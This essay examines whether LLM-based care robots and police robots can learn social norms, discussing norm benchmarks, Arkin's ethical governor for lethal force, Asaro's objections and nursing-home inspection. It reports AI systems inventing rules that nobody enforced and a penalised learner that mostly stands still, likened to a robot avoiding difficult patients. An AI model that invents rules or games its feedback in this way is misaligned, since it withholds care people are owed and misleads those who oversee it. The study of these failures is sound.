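In most care robots built on LLMs, one program turns speech into text, the LLM composes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. In a few, the LLM also turns a spoken command into one of the robot's fixed functions. Mistakes can occur at any of these steps. If the speech program transcribes "not now" as "now", the robot will break a norm that its LLM could otherwise have followed. In one trial that Qiu and colleagues describe, a system built on the older model GPT-3.5 often interrupted elderly Swedish users and gave slow, repetitive or outdated answers.

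A robot that uses an LLM can acquire norms in five ways. The LLM absorbs some from its training text, and developers can train it further on particular norms. A hospital can put rules or examples of good conduct in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The robot can also learn on site from what people do and how they react. An LLM's training normally ends before it goes into use, so on-site lessons last only if the robot's software records them and feeds them back into the prompt.

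### Everyday norms that models fail to use

Training should at least cover norms that hold almost everywhere, such as serving drinks in clean cups. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs use these norms to interpret requests. If somebody asks for a mug when one is clean and two are dirty, the right choice depends on whether they are serving coffee or washing up. The researchers checked scenes like this with 210 people, kept 51 of the scenes, and generated 9,000 variations.

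GPT-4.1 chose the expected object 57.0 per cent of the time when given only the description, the best result among 12 models. Adding a precise description of the scene in formal logic raised this only to 59.6 per cent. When the researchers also listed the social norms, GPT-4.1 scored 99.6 per cent. The average for all 12 models rose from about 44 to 71 per cent.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack strong knowledge of implicit norms. But GPT-4.1 would presumably answer, if asked, that people serve drinks in clean cups. It seems more likely that the model had learned the norm but did not detect that it applied to the request. That would be a very mild failure of moral sensitivity, which a reminder in the prompt would largely correct.

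The list of norms may also have helped by revealing which considerations the researchers had in mind. People did not find the answers obvious either. Depending on the norm, 31 to 65 per cent of their responses picked only the expected object, though many others included it among several. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may need less prompting.

Models that followed one norm well did not always follow another well. Those that were better at choosing clean tools for cooking tended to be worse at clearing up hazards before dirty items. A care home that tested a robot only on serving meals could therefore badly misjudge how it would handle broken glass on the floor.

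### Learning a rule that nobody states

A local norm is harder because the model cannot have learned it in advance. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with invented, arbitrary norms. An LLM controls a newcomer in a simulated café, laid out on a grid, where several other characters are also active. The newcomer has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. One hidden norm from a set of 50 applies to everyone. The norm might be that people leave only by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag, or sit only in the area for their shirt colour.

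Nothing physically prevents a violation, but a red cross marks the offender for one turn afterward. The newcomer has 200 turns to learn the norm. On each turn, the LLM chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm. The researchers then freeze the last guess and set new tasks in the same café and in an unfamiliar place, such as a library or hospital. In these tasks, the shortest route always breaks the norm, and the newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without a violation.

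| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The models mainly had difficulty discovering the norm. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7 per cent for reaching its goals when norm violations were not counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. The leading models also applied what they did learn fairly well in new places.

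The human figure is less impressive than it looks. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm, and Li and colleagues report only the best. At least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeded would be

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

This equals 88 per cent when *p* is only about 41 per cent. The average participant could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues used the human results to confirm that the tasks were solvable, not to estimate how well people usually do.

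Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.4 per cent of tasks when the norm concerned where anyone could go, but in only 30.3 per cent when it concerned who could use a shared space, door or seat. Many norms on a ward also depend on who is involved. For example, whether a nurse may insist that a patient take a medicine depends partly on whether the patient is there voluntarily.

### Why watching others taught the models so little

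A newcomer usually guessed the norm better after breaking it. Its guess improved less when another character broke the norm, and hardly at all when others obeyed it. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody should move within six squares of a character from another group. Over the next 56 turns, other characters made 173 such moves without penalty. The model kept its guess until one of its own moves received a red cross.

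Part of the difference may come from how the researchers presented the evidence. The prompt included a written statement whenever the model broke the norm, and the model's memory kept a record of those turns. Another character's violation appeared only as a cross in the current picture. Once the cross disappeared, the model had no record of the violation unless it had mentioned the cross in its notes. Li and colleagues could test this explanation by recording everyone's violations in the same way.

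Missing records would not explain the 173 moves, though, because the prompt listed the other characters' positions on every turn and kept them for ten turns. That was enough information to show that nobody was keeping their distance, but the model seems not to have compared its guess with what the others were doing.

A robot that learns mainly from its own violations has to commit them first. If it violates a queueing norm, this is only a nuisance. But if a frightened patient refuses medicine, the robot could press them to take it before it learns that nurses on that ward don't do that. The patient might also be too frightened to object, and then the robot would learn nothing from the violation.

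Penalties can teach a machine to do very little. Li and colleagues trained simpler programs by trial and error, with a million moves for each norm. One type of program reached every goal in the café when violations and collisions were not penalised, but once they were, its score for reaching goals fell to 10.7 per cent and it stood still on 55 per cent of turns. A care robot that learned from complaints could similarly improve its record by avoiding difficult patients.

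Training an LLM on some norms did little to help it learn others. The researchers trained a small open model on 33 norms related to 17 others on which it had never succeeded. Training it to judge whether another character's move was a violation raised its accuracy at that from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, but it still never completed the full task. When trained both to judge others and to choose its own moves, it succeeded in seven of 51 attempts (13.7 per cent). Even then, it hardly revised its guesses after watching others. A larger model might benefit more, but the result suggests that a robot that can spot violations may not be able to learn new norms.

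### Enforced rules and mere habits

Systems can also infer rules that don't exist. After 200 turns, Claude Opus 5 often stated several rules, and 43 per cent of all the rules it stated followed from neither the norm nor its instructions. In one case, it correctly learned that the queue bent to the left, but also invented an exit route and some forbidden areas. Such errors could matter in a care home. A robot might conclude that nobody may enter a certain resident's room in the afternoon, when in fact nobody has had a reason to.

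Real disapproval is usually less clear than a red cross. Colleagues may go quiet or stop helping somebody who has broken a rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs with this kind of sanction. An LLM newcomer answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by debating them with two other LLM agents. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol or writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise they reply "No response."

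Newcomers could not learn the rule from a record of the last ten debates, even when they ran on a frontier model such as Claude Sonnet. They did considerably better when the researchers added a component that looked for a pattern in the others' messages and edited the newcomer's message to match. But this component also copied habits that nobody enforced. If one agent used a triangle, the newcomer might use triangles too, and some models copied such habits more often than they followed the real rule.

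Copying everything can be sensible when it has little downside and nobody explains the rules. Preschool children also copy pointless actions, but Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that they do so less when copying has drawbacks. The researchers therefore limited each newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents habits that used many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The newcomers kept copying. With the model that had been best at following norms, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. The word limit alone might lower accuracy, but it would not explain why the newcomers wasted words on the habits.

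GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a similar check in NormGym. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which the model had always succeeded and gave the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of them. A visible cross probably makes it easier to tell a rule from a habit than silence does, though the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

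Staff on a ward have many habits that a robot should not copy. If nurses on a busy shift often leave a patient's door open, the robot may infer that the door should be left open. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, a norm differs from a habit because people demand it of one another. Current tests suggest that LLMs identify what people do much more reliably than what people demand of one another.

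### Whom a robot helps first in four countries

Some norms vary between countries, so a robot may need different priorities in Mexico and Japan. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked four LLMs to choose whom a robot should help first. In one scenario, a therapy robot can prevent severe distress in either three residents with dementia or one. In another, a companion robot must choose between an upset child and an upset grandparent. In a third, only one rehabilitation session is available, for either a chief executive or a homeless patient.

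The nine scenarios covered care, education and public services. The researchers wrote each in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico, with four styles of prompt. They ran every version 100 times on each model, which gave 57,600 choices.

For comparison, they used the national preferences from the Moral Machine experiment. Americans, for example, were more inclined than Japanese participants to save the larger group. A model tracks this difference if it favours the larger group more often in the American version than in the Japanese one. Across all pairs of countries, the researchers calculated

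τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

including ties in the total. A score of 1 means that the model always ranks the countries correctly, and 0 means that it is right as often as it is wrong. The overall score was 0.086. Mistral Large reached 0.315, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite were all close to zero.

Naming the country in the prompt made no overall difference, and asking the model to reason step by step lowered the score to −0.079. Adding examples raised it the most, to 0.319. But these examples described each country's tendency in words the researchers had matched to the Moral Machine results, so the models had a strong hint about the answer. They still often got the order wrong. For choices between many people and few, the examples made tracking worse.

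Ng and Kasneci report that about 31 per cent of the models' results in English and Spanish met their standard for calibration, compared with about 18 per cent in Chinese and Japanese. To meet it, a model must place a country correctly relative to the others and favour the option that its people favour. If only the first requirement counts, the figures are 39 per cent for English, 40 for Spanish, 37 for Chinese and 44 for Japanese, so the Western languages no longer have an advantage. The models seem to have adjusted for weaker Chinese and Japanese preferences, but often so much that they favoured the opposite option.

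Matching national preferences would not make a robot's choices right. The data come from people deciding in 2016 and 2017 whom a car should kill, which is a poor guide to who should get a therapy session. In every country compared, people also tended to favour those of higher status. A robot that matched this preference exactly would discriminate more in some countries than in others, which a designer should not count as success. Ng and Kasneci agree that the preferences are not a moral standard, and accept that rights and anti-discrimination law may override them.

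The inconsistency between models is more worrying than their failure to match the public's judgments. In the American status scenarios, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite about 90 per cent. In the rehabilitation scenario, GPT-4o usually favoured the homeless patient over the chief executive, but when rebooking tickets it favoured a celebrity over an ordinary traveller. Azeem and colleagues (2024), cited by Ng and Kasneci, had found that LLM-driven robots were more likely to discriminate against some groups than others. A patient's place in the queue could therefore depend on which model the hospital had bought, without patients or staff having agreed to this.

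These four models are older than the leading ones in NormGym, and newer models may choose differently. Each combination of setting and trade-off also had only one scenario, so a detail of that scenario may explain some of the results. Norms also vary within a country. Two hospitals in the same city can have different norms about refused medicine, and a national average would be wrong for at least one of them.

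### Missing knowledge and missing learning

If a robot breaks a norm, a hospital can check whether it is able to apply that norm by stating it and trying again. With requests for mugs and spatulas, stating the norms removed nearly all of GPT-4.1's errors, so the model could apply them once reminded which ones mattered. Better training or a short list of written rules may be enough to fix this kind of failure.

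The newcomers in NormGym also improved greatly when told the norm, but for a different reason. Earlier training could not have taught them an arbitrary rule, so their failure was in learning from others. Copying one agent's triangles was also a failure to learn, because the evidence about which behaviour mattered was available. A longer list of general norms would not solve either problem.

The audit fits neither description well. Its best prompts described the local tendency, but the models often did not follow it, especially when one group was larger than the other. In choices between groups of different sizes, 40 of GPT-4o's 48 results showed no useful difference between countries. This looks more like a fixed preference for helping the larger group, which new information did not easily change.

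On this evidence, a care home should tell a robot its important norms rather than expect it to learn them by watching. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in 9.3 per cent of the café tasks even when it knew the norm. At that rate, a robot giving 180 doses a day would fail about 17 times daily. A rule against force would therefore also need a physical safeguard, such as a weak arm.

Staff can't write everything down either. They may not realise they have a rule about waiting until after a meal until somebody breaks it. But a robot that talks can ask, which none of the newcomers in these experiments could do. A nurse's one-sentence answer to "Should I try again now or wait?" could replace weeks of observation. The robot could then follow a stated rule instead of having to learn it by watching, and LLMs are much better at following stated rules. It would still have to notice that it didn't know the rule,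 and the rules Claude Opus 5 invented suggest that this could be difficult.

### A test in a care home

NormGym's norms are fixed, everyone sees each violation at once, and scripted characters stand in for people. In a real home, norms change, several apply together, and two carers may react differently to the same act. Some of these differences make learning harder in a home, but real norms also usually have a purpose. A model that understands why people let residents finish a meal in peace could use that reason to guess other norms. The grid world's norms lack such purposes by design, so its results could overstate or understate how well care robots would learn norms.

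A fair test would use two care homes with different norms on harmless matters, such as who chooses the television channel or whether carers wait for an answer after knocking. Before the robot arrived, researchers would interview staff and residents to identify about 40 norms that people insist on, as distinct from habits that nobody would miss. The robot would only watch and listen for two weeks. It would then say what it would do in new situations, including one where a resident refuses medicine, and people from the home would judge its answers.

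The researchers would compare four versions of the same robot: one that had not watched, one that had watched, one with a written list of the norms, and one that had watched and could ask staff five questions a day. New carers would take the same test on their first day and again after two weeks, and the researchers would report their average score, not the best. They would also count the rules that the robots and carers invented and the habits they mistook for norms.

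If the written list brought the robot up to the level of the experienced carers, the robot would have lacked only knowledge of the norms. If two weeks of watching helped the new carers but not the robot, the robot would have a problem with learning. If the questions closed the gap, the home would have a practical solution, though the weakness would remain. The robot that had watched would then move to the second home, because carers who change jobs also have to drop some of their old norms. If it kept following the first home's rules, it would have memorised them without learning to notice when they no longer applied.

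## Whether the power to use force changes the case

A care robot that offers a pill at the wrong moment can try again later, but a police robot that mistakes a phone for a gun may do irreversible harm. To base a police robot on folk moral judgment, designers would have to know both what people think is right and whether they see danger accurately, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

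### What police robots do and who controls them

American police mostly use robots to look at and reach things. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) mentions their use for finding missing people, reaching barricaded suspects, collecting evidence and, in rare cases, using force. Drones do much of the routine work. Police in Oceanside, California, made 1,933 flights in a year with 16 drones, according to *Oceanside police add two drones to military-grade inventory* (The Coast News, 2026). The department says it flies them only in response to calls and on planned raids.

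In China, robots deal with the public more directly. Fifteen wheeled humanoids began work in Hangzhou on 1 May 2026, guiding pedestrians and recording offences such as riding an electric bicycle without a helmet. A robot that detects an offence gives at least three spoken warnings, then sends its record to the traffic police, and an officer decides what to do. It cannot fine or arrest anybody, according to Kurir's *Ne pišu kazne i ne hapse, ali sve vide* (2026). The manufacturer has 50 robots in eight cities and wants about 200 by the end of 2026.

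The Bantian area of Shenzhen has opened a police station equipped with humanoids, robot dogs, drones and self-driving patrol cars. The authorities say the machines will assist officers, not replace them, according to NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026). When a humanoid patrolled beside special police at a Shenzhen tourist attraction in December 2025, officials called it a demonstration, Press.lv's *Робот вышел в патруль с полицией* reports.

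None of these reports describes a robot that may decide for itself to use force, but police can already use force through one. In July 2026, San Diego's council approved an armoured vehicle called the TAC-CAT, which an officer can drive from inside or by remote control. Garrick's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* reports that it can break through walls and release gas. The police call it "a shield, not a sword", though a recent California bill would have counted chemical agents as weapons, according to the text on GovBuddy. The criminologist Ivan Sun says that the use of force by robots themselves is coming, according to The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028*.

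### Dallas, San Francisco and the rules since

In July 2016, a sniper in Dallas killed five police officers and then got into a standoff with police. They attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, sent the robot to him and detonated the explosive. Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, report that this was the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot. Officers made all the decisions, so any failure of moral sensitivity was theirs. Critics called the blast excessive because the man was already wounded and cornered. Welinder, in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force*, thought too little was known about the standoff to judge.

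San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–3 in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in emergencies. According to the Los Angeles Times article *San Francisco supervisors vote to allow police to deploy robots that kill* (2022), the police had a dozen working ground robots and no plans to fit them with guns, but they wanted the option of explosive charges. Officers would first have to try other tactics or conclude that they would fail, and only a few senior officers could approve the use of a robot.

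In December the city reversed course and became the first to ban deadly force by robot, according to the digital-rights group EFF. EFF thinks the ban is too narrow and should also cover drones and less lethal weapons such as pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers.

Wider bans have made slow progress. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have outlawed weapons on robots with no exception for the police, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024). A second bill, SB 93, failed in February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB93*. The Massachusetts House backed a ban on weaponised robots almost unanimously in 2026, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. New York City's police department has only an internal policy against arming robots. A councilmember introduced a bill in April 2026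 to make that policy law, but the bill leaves out drones, according to Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026). At the end of November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that there were still no laws protecting Americans from armed police robots.

The Policing Project, which drafts rules for police, proposes a moratorium that would also forbid using a robot to physically threaten somebody. This addition is sensible because an unarmed 98-kilogram robot can confine a person by blocking a doorway.

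### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a way to build legal limits into an armed robot. His ethical governor is the software layer that Ramanayake and Nallur later adapted for their care robot. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a version for military robots, which works between the program that proposes an action and the motors or weapons that would carry it out. A human must first have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then goes through these steps:

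1. The robot's controller proposes an attack.
2. An evidence module turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is near a hospital".
3. The governor retrieves the constraints that apply. Each is a prohibition or an obligation, with a logical condition and a note of its source in the laws of war or the rules of engagement.
4. If the identification is too uncertain, or the condition of any prohibition is true, the governor blocks the attack.
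5. If no obligation requires the attack, the governor blocks it too.
6. Otherwise, it searches for the weapon, aim and position that would stop the target with the least harm to bystanders. If the harm would still be out of proportion, it blocks the attack.

With T for a sufficiently certain target, F for prohibitions, O for obligations and P for proportionality, the governor releases an attack only if

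T ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ P

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". One true prohibition is therefore enough to stop an attack, whatever the benefits. This is an advantage over Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner, in which enough missed doses could outweigh the norm against forcing medicine on a patient. A hospital could give its robot the prohibition "the patient refuses and nobody is in immediate danger", and the governor would block force whenever that statement was true. But if the speech program missed the refusal, the governor would treat the statement as false.

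In one simulated test, an armed drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were protected. In another, it approved a bombing position that spared a hospital and a block of flats but could have killed the people in a taxi. The laws of war can permit such deaths if the target is important enough. Police could hardly follow the same rule, so a police robot would need different constraints in its governor as well as different weapons.

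Arkin and colleagues also assumed that the robot can tell legitimate targets from other people. They conceded that this was beyond existing technology in most situations, but believed that machines could eventually do it better than humans.

The care version has to start actions as well as stop them. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) describes this version, designed for people with Parkinson's disease, which can leave the face blank and make feelings hard to read. The robot watches a session between patient and caregiver and steps in when somebody's dignity is at risk. It has six if-then rules based on clinical manuals. Four cover a patient who yells, swears, interrupts or stays silent for too long, one covers a patient who leaves the seat early, and one covers danger to either person. To detect yelling, the robot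 measures the patient's average volume in the first few minutes, then checks whether the voice stays above that level by a set margin for a set time.

Although the robot is supposed to protect the dignity of both patient and caregiver, the first five rules all concern the patient's behaviour. A caregiver who shouted would break none of them. The rules also don't cover refusing treatment, so if a patient stood up to get away from a pill, the robot would detect only that the seat was empty. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* reports that the designers sought outside opinions by showing videos of the robot's interventions to people aged 60 or over. Viewers could say whether an intervention seemed rude, but they would be less likely to notice a missing rule.

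### Asaro's case against robotic force

The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks the hard part of policing is making the judgments that a governor would need as inputs. He develops the argument in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!* (2016) and in a longer draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?* (2016). He starts from the United Nations' 1990 principles on police use of force. On his reading, force is lawful only if it is necessary to prevent imminent death or grave injury, is used only against the person posing the threat, is proportionate to it, and leaves somebody accountable to the public.

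A robot would therefore have to recognise a threat, which depends on what a person can do and what they intend. Somebody reaching into a pocket may be getting a weapon or the identity card an officer has just asked for. Almost any object can be a weapon, and a child's toy can look like a gun. Local custom matters too, since a knife may be a religious item and carrying a rifle may be legal. A robot would also need to recognise people who cannot respond as it expects, including those who are deaf, mentally ill or having a seizure. Asaro mentions a deaf man whom police shot for failing to obey spoken orders. Shim and Arkin's rule about silence could cause a similar but much milder mistake, because Parkinson's often weakens the voice.

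Designers would also have to choose which law to build in. American rules on force vary from place to place, and Asaro says many allow force simply to make people obey lawful orders, which the UN principles do not. A robot built to follow such a rule would violate human rights.

Some of Asaro's technical doubts may date quickly. He expected software to be no better than people at telling toy guns from real ones, and image recognition has improved since 2016. Judging intent is harder to solve with better cameras, because a person may make the same movement before firing a shot or giving a polite answer. But human officers also often misjudge intent, so the argument by itself shows that force is risky whenever intent is unclear, whoever uses it. To show that robots should never use force, Asaro also needs either the claim that a machine should not be permitted to make this decision or evidence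 that machines would decide less well than officers do.

He is right, though, that performing better than the average officer would be a poor standard. A robot that wrongly shot people slightly less often could still be unacceptable, especially if police sent it to many more encounters.

### A robot that does not fear for its life

Officers sometimes shoot because they are frightened. The Future of Life Institute suggests that panic may have contributed to the death of Philando Castile, whom a police officer shot in 2016. A robot, or an officer controlling one from a safe distance, can wait to see what is in somebody's hand. Arkin and colleagues' military robot is meant to use that time to gather more evidence when its identification is uncertain. *Policing Police Robots* points out that robots could also make arrests and searches safer for suspects.

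This is a good argument for sending robots into dangerous places, but it weakens the case for arming them. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins told Marketplace that a threat to a robot is only a threat to property, which may remove the justification for lethal force. The police could no longer claim self-defence and would have to show that somebody else was in danger, as they could if a gunman held hostages. Even then, as a writer on the blog Duck of Minerva argues, a robot that can deliver a bomb can usually deliver tear gas, so it would be harder to claim that killing was the only option.

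Keeping officers safe may also make force more common. EFF warns of "mission creep", in which police acquire equipment for emergencies and then start using it for everyday work. Suppose a police department handles 100 standoffs a year and uses force in 20. A robot halves the rate to 10 per cent, but because sending it puts officers at so little risk, they now use it in 300 incidents a year. They would use force 30 times instead of 20, even though each incident was less likely to involve force.

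### What a reasonable officer would do

American courts judge an officer's decision by how the situation would have looked to a "reasonable officer on the scene", a phrase the New Statesman quotes in describing a Supreme Court ruling. The test is not whether most people approved of the decision. To justify deadly force, Welinder says, police must have believed either that it was necessary to protect the public or that they faced an immediate threat of death or serious harm. The UN principles are stricter and permit intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life.

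A popular vote would be a bad substitute for either test. Voters who learned afterwards that a gun was a toy would know something the officer did not. They might also care less about the rights of a suspect from a group they disliked, although members of disliked groups benefit most from a right against unjustified violence.

The reasonable officer is an idealised judge who is trained, attentive and free of racial prejudice, but has only the facts available at the time. Unlike Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's ideal, this one allows some ignorance, because it would be unfair to blame an officer for not knowing what nobody could have known. The test still depends on who describes what was reasonable. Asaro recounts that after Los Angeles police beat Rodney King as he lay on the ground, experts went through the video frame by frame and presented a movement of his ankle as a sign that he meant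 to get up and fight.

A police robot should arguably get less benefit of the doubt than a human officer, because the law's tolerance of hasty decisions makes most sense for someone whose own life is in danger. The robot's designers also have months to decide what it should do when a person reaches into a pocket.

The public has a legitimate say in general rules. Under a California law, elected councils decide each year whether police may keep equipment such as drones and armoured vehicles. They consider whether there are reasonable alternatives and whether the policy for its use protects civil rights, according to The Coast News' *Carlsbad police report no complaints over military equipment use* (2026). Although a council can ban robots from carrying explosives, it cannot decide in advance whether a particular man is dangerous.

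### Where folk judgment is least safe

Safe policing requires officers to share some of the public's understanding. Asaro points out that people need to know which gestures an officer will take as a threat and which as cooperation. If most people think raised hands mean surrender, a robot should interpret them that way too, which could save lives. This is Malle and Scheutz's argument from predictability.

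Learning from people which strangers look dangerous is much less safe. Racial prejudice can affect what people see, so a robot trained on their impressions could learn the prejudice along with the useful signs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot meets 10,000 people, of whom 100 are about to attack somebody, and detects 95 of the attackers. The other 9,900 people belong to two racial groups of equal size, and the robot has learned to raise false alarms for 1 per cent of one group and 3 per cent of the other. It would raise about 50 false alarms in the first group and 150 in the second. Roughly two-thirds of all its alarms would be false, and three-quarters of the false alarms would be about people in the second group.

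An ethical governor could apply every rule correctly and still receive the statement "this person is a threat" for each of those 200 people. Asking more members of the public would not remove a prejudice they share. Requiring more certainty would reduce the false alarms, but the robot would probably miss more attackers, and somebody would have to decide how many misses to accept.

A robot with equal error rates across groups could still treat them unequally. Police may send it mainly to poor and minority neighbourhoods because earlier patrols recorded more crime there. It would then record more offences in those places, which would seem to justify sending it back. Asaro expects automation to reproduce this pattern unless communities have a say in how police use the machines.

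It is also unclear whose norms the robot should learn. In San Francisco, supporters of the 2022 proposal wanted to protect lives in emergencies, while opponents said it would further militarise a force already too aggressive with poor and minority communities. The two sides may disagree because they have had different experiences of the police. A robot that learned the average view across the city could give the least weight to the views of the people it would meet most often.

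### Whether people obey a robot officer

LaPresse's *Cina, i robot vigili urbani diventano sempre più "intelligenti"* (2026) reported in September that, according to Hangzhou's traffic police, their robots had dissuaded people from more than 230,000 offences since 1 May. If there were still 15 robots, that is about 107 offences per robot per day. The police also say the system has reduced rush-hour pressure on officers at main junctions by 30 to 50 per cent.

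These figures suggest that the robots are useful, but they are weak evidence that people obey them. Some pedestrians would have stepped back without a warning, and others may have obeyed because they knew the robot could report them to a human officer. In a better test, researchers would place an officer, a robot or a loudspeaker at the same crossings on randomly chosen days, use the same wording for every warning, and count how many people complied with the first one. They could also vary whether a sign said that police were watching. If as many people complied with the loudspeaker as with the robot, they would be responding to the warning or the threat of a fine, and the humanoid body would add little.

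Accepting force from a robot is different from obeying its instructions. A frightened suspect may obey an armed robot completely while thinking it has no right to be there. Scheutz and Malle observed that surprisingly little research had examined whether and when people would find it acceptable for autonomous robots to use lethal force. In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues compare views on a related question across cultures.

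### The officer and the nurse

A nurse usually acts for the patient's good and with the patient's consent. A patient who dislikes a care robot may be able to ask for a human. Police often act against someone's wishes to protect other people, and a suspect cannot choose a different officer or simply leave. The suspect's consent cannot justify a mistake, so the justification has to come from public rules that a court can enforce.

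The patient in compulsory treatment is in some ways closer to the suspect, because that patient cannot leave either and the hospital may be able to use force lawfully. The important difference is that the hospital robot has time to stop and call a doctor, since the drug is not indispensable. During a shooting, somebody could die while a police robot waits for a human decision. Speed is therefore the best argument for letting a police robot decide for itself, but it applies to very few encounters, and a wrong identification would do the most harm in those same encounters.

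For now, the evidence supports robots that observe, carry things and talk, with a human deciding on any force. Opponents of police robots should become more willing to accept them if unarmed robots reduced total injuries without leading police to use force more often. Police could test this by randomly making a robot available for some standoffs but not others. Researchers would need about 200 standoffs in each group to detect a drop in the share involving force from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Oceanside deployed its armoured vehicle twice in the past year. If similar departments each had about two standoffs a year, the trial would need about 100 of them for two years.

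Supporters of robots that decide for themselves would need a different test. Developers could give a system recordings of real encounters it had never seen, including some with people with disabilities, toy guns or hands reaching into pockets, and stop each recording before the outcome was clear. If the system raised many false alarms, or raised more for one racial group, supporters should give up the idea of letting it use force. If it made far fewer mistakes than trained officers in every group, Asaro's doubts about whether robots can recognise threats would be much weaker, though his objection to letting a machine decide would remain. The police would also have to show that the robot could not have ended the same encounters by waiting.

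## Whether regulators can hold machines to social norms

A duty to treat people with respect is much harder to enforce than a ban on armed police robots, because a regulator can see whether a robot is armed. Inspectors need requirements that they can check and would all apply in the same way. Social norms are mostly unwritten, they differ between wards and change over time, and people on the same ward may disagree about them.

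Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) define a rule as a norm that tells people what to do, or not do, in particular circumstances, and a standard as one that requires them to pursue a value or goal without specifying the actions. For example, "no contact after a refusal" is a rule, and "treat residents with respect" is a standard.

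### Writing a test for pressure

Suppose a regulator wants to stop robots from pressuring residents who refuse medicine. It could write the requirement in at least four ways.

| Requirement | How an inspector would check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| No contact after a refusal | Search the robot's log for later contact | A resident who said "not now" and wanted a reminder after lunch |
| At most one reminder every two hours | Count the reminders | A single reminder that frightens the resident |
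| Few residents give in after a second reminder | Compare their answers before and after | Whether the robot wore them down or gave them a good reason |
| Do not pressure a resident who refuses | Judge recordings of the robot | Fear left over from an earlier visit, which the recording does not show |

The two-hour limit would still let a robot ask seven times in a 14-hour day. A manufacturer could also comply by having the robot wait silently beside the bed between reminders. All four versions depend on a person or machine recognising the refusal. If a resident turns her face to the wall and the robot logs "no response", an inspector who reads only the log will find no refusal to check.

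A sensible regulator would probably combine rules with a standard. It could write a few rules against acts that are almost always wrong, such as touching a resident who has refused, blocking the door or threatening to withhold a meal, and use a standard for everything else. This works only if different inspectors apply the standard in much the same way.

### What nursing-home inspectors could agree on

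In 1987 Australia introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, which governments, the industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another required a homelike environment. The Braithwaites at first thought nobody could rate such things consistently. To test this, they sent an independent rater into 50 homes at the same time as the government's inspection team. The rater and the team separately judged each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action.

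The rater and the team gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88 per cent of homes, and in 94 per cent after comparing notes. Their total scores correlated at 0.93.

American inspectors had far more detailed requirements. By 1986 there were over 500 federal requirements, and most inspectors also had to check state ones, which brought the total above a thousand. In one study of 20 homes in Wisconsin, state and federal inspectors cited 437 violations but agreed on only 8 per cent of them. The federal visits came about a month later, which may explain some of the disagreement. When two teams visited at the same time in a later study, they agreed on 58 per cent.

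The Australian and American percentages measure different things. The Wisconsin inspectors disagreed about roughly 400 violations, or 20 per home. If they were checking 500 requirements in each home, they agreed on about 96 per cent, mostly because neither team had found a problem. But the Australian raters agreed about as often on failures as on passes, so easy passes do not explain their consistency.

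Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched inspections in both countries and concluded that the length of the American list was a cause of the inconsistency. American inspectors could not remember a thousand requirements, so they formed an overall view that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite, often with several to choose from. The Australian teams discussed the evidence on every standard and explained their ratings to the home's managers. A regulator who wrote 200 rules about how robots may remind people could therefore get less consistent enforcement than one who wrote a single standard and trained inspectors to discuss it.

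This evidence is more than 30 years old, and it shows consistency only within a state. The Braithwaites suspected that inspectors from different states would disagree. Inspectors can also agree on a rating that is wrong.

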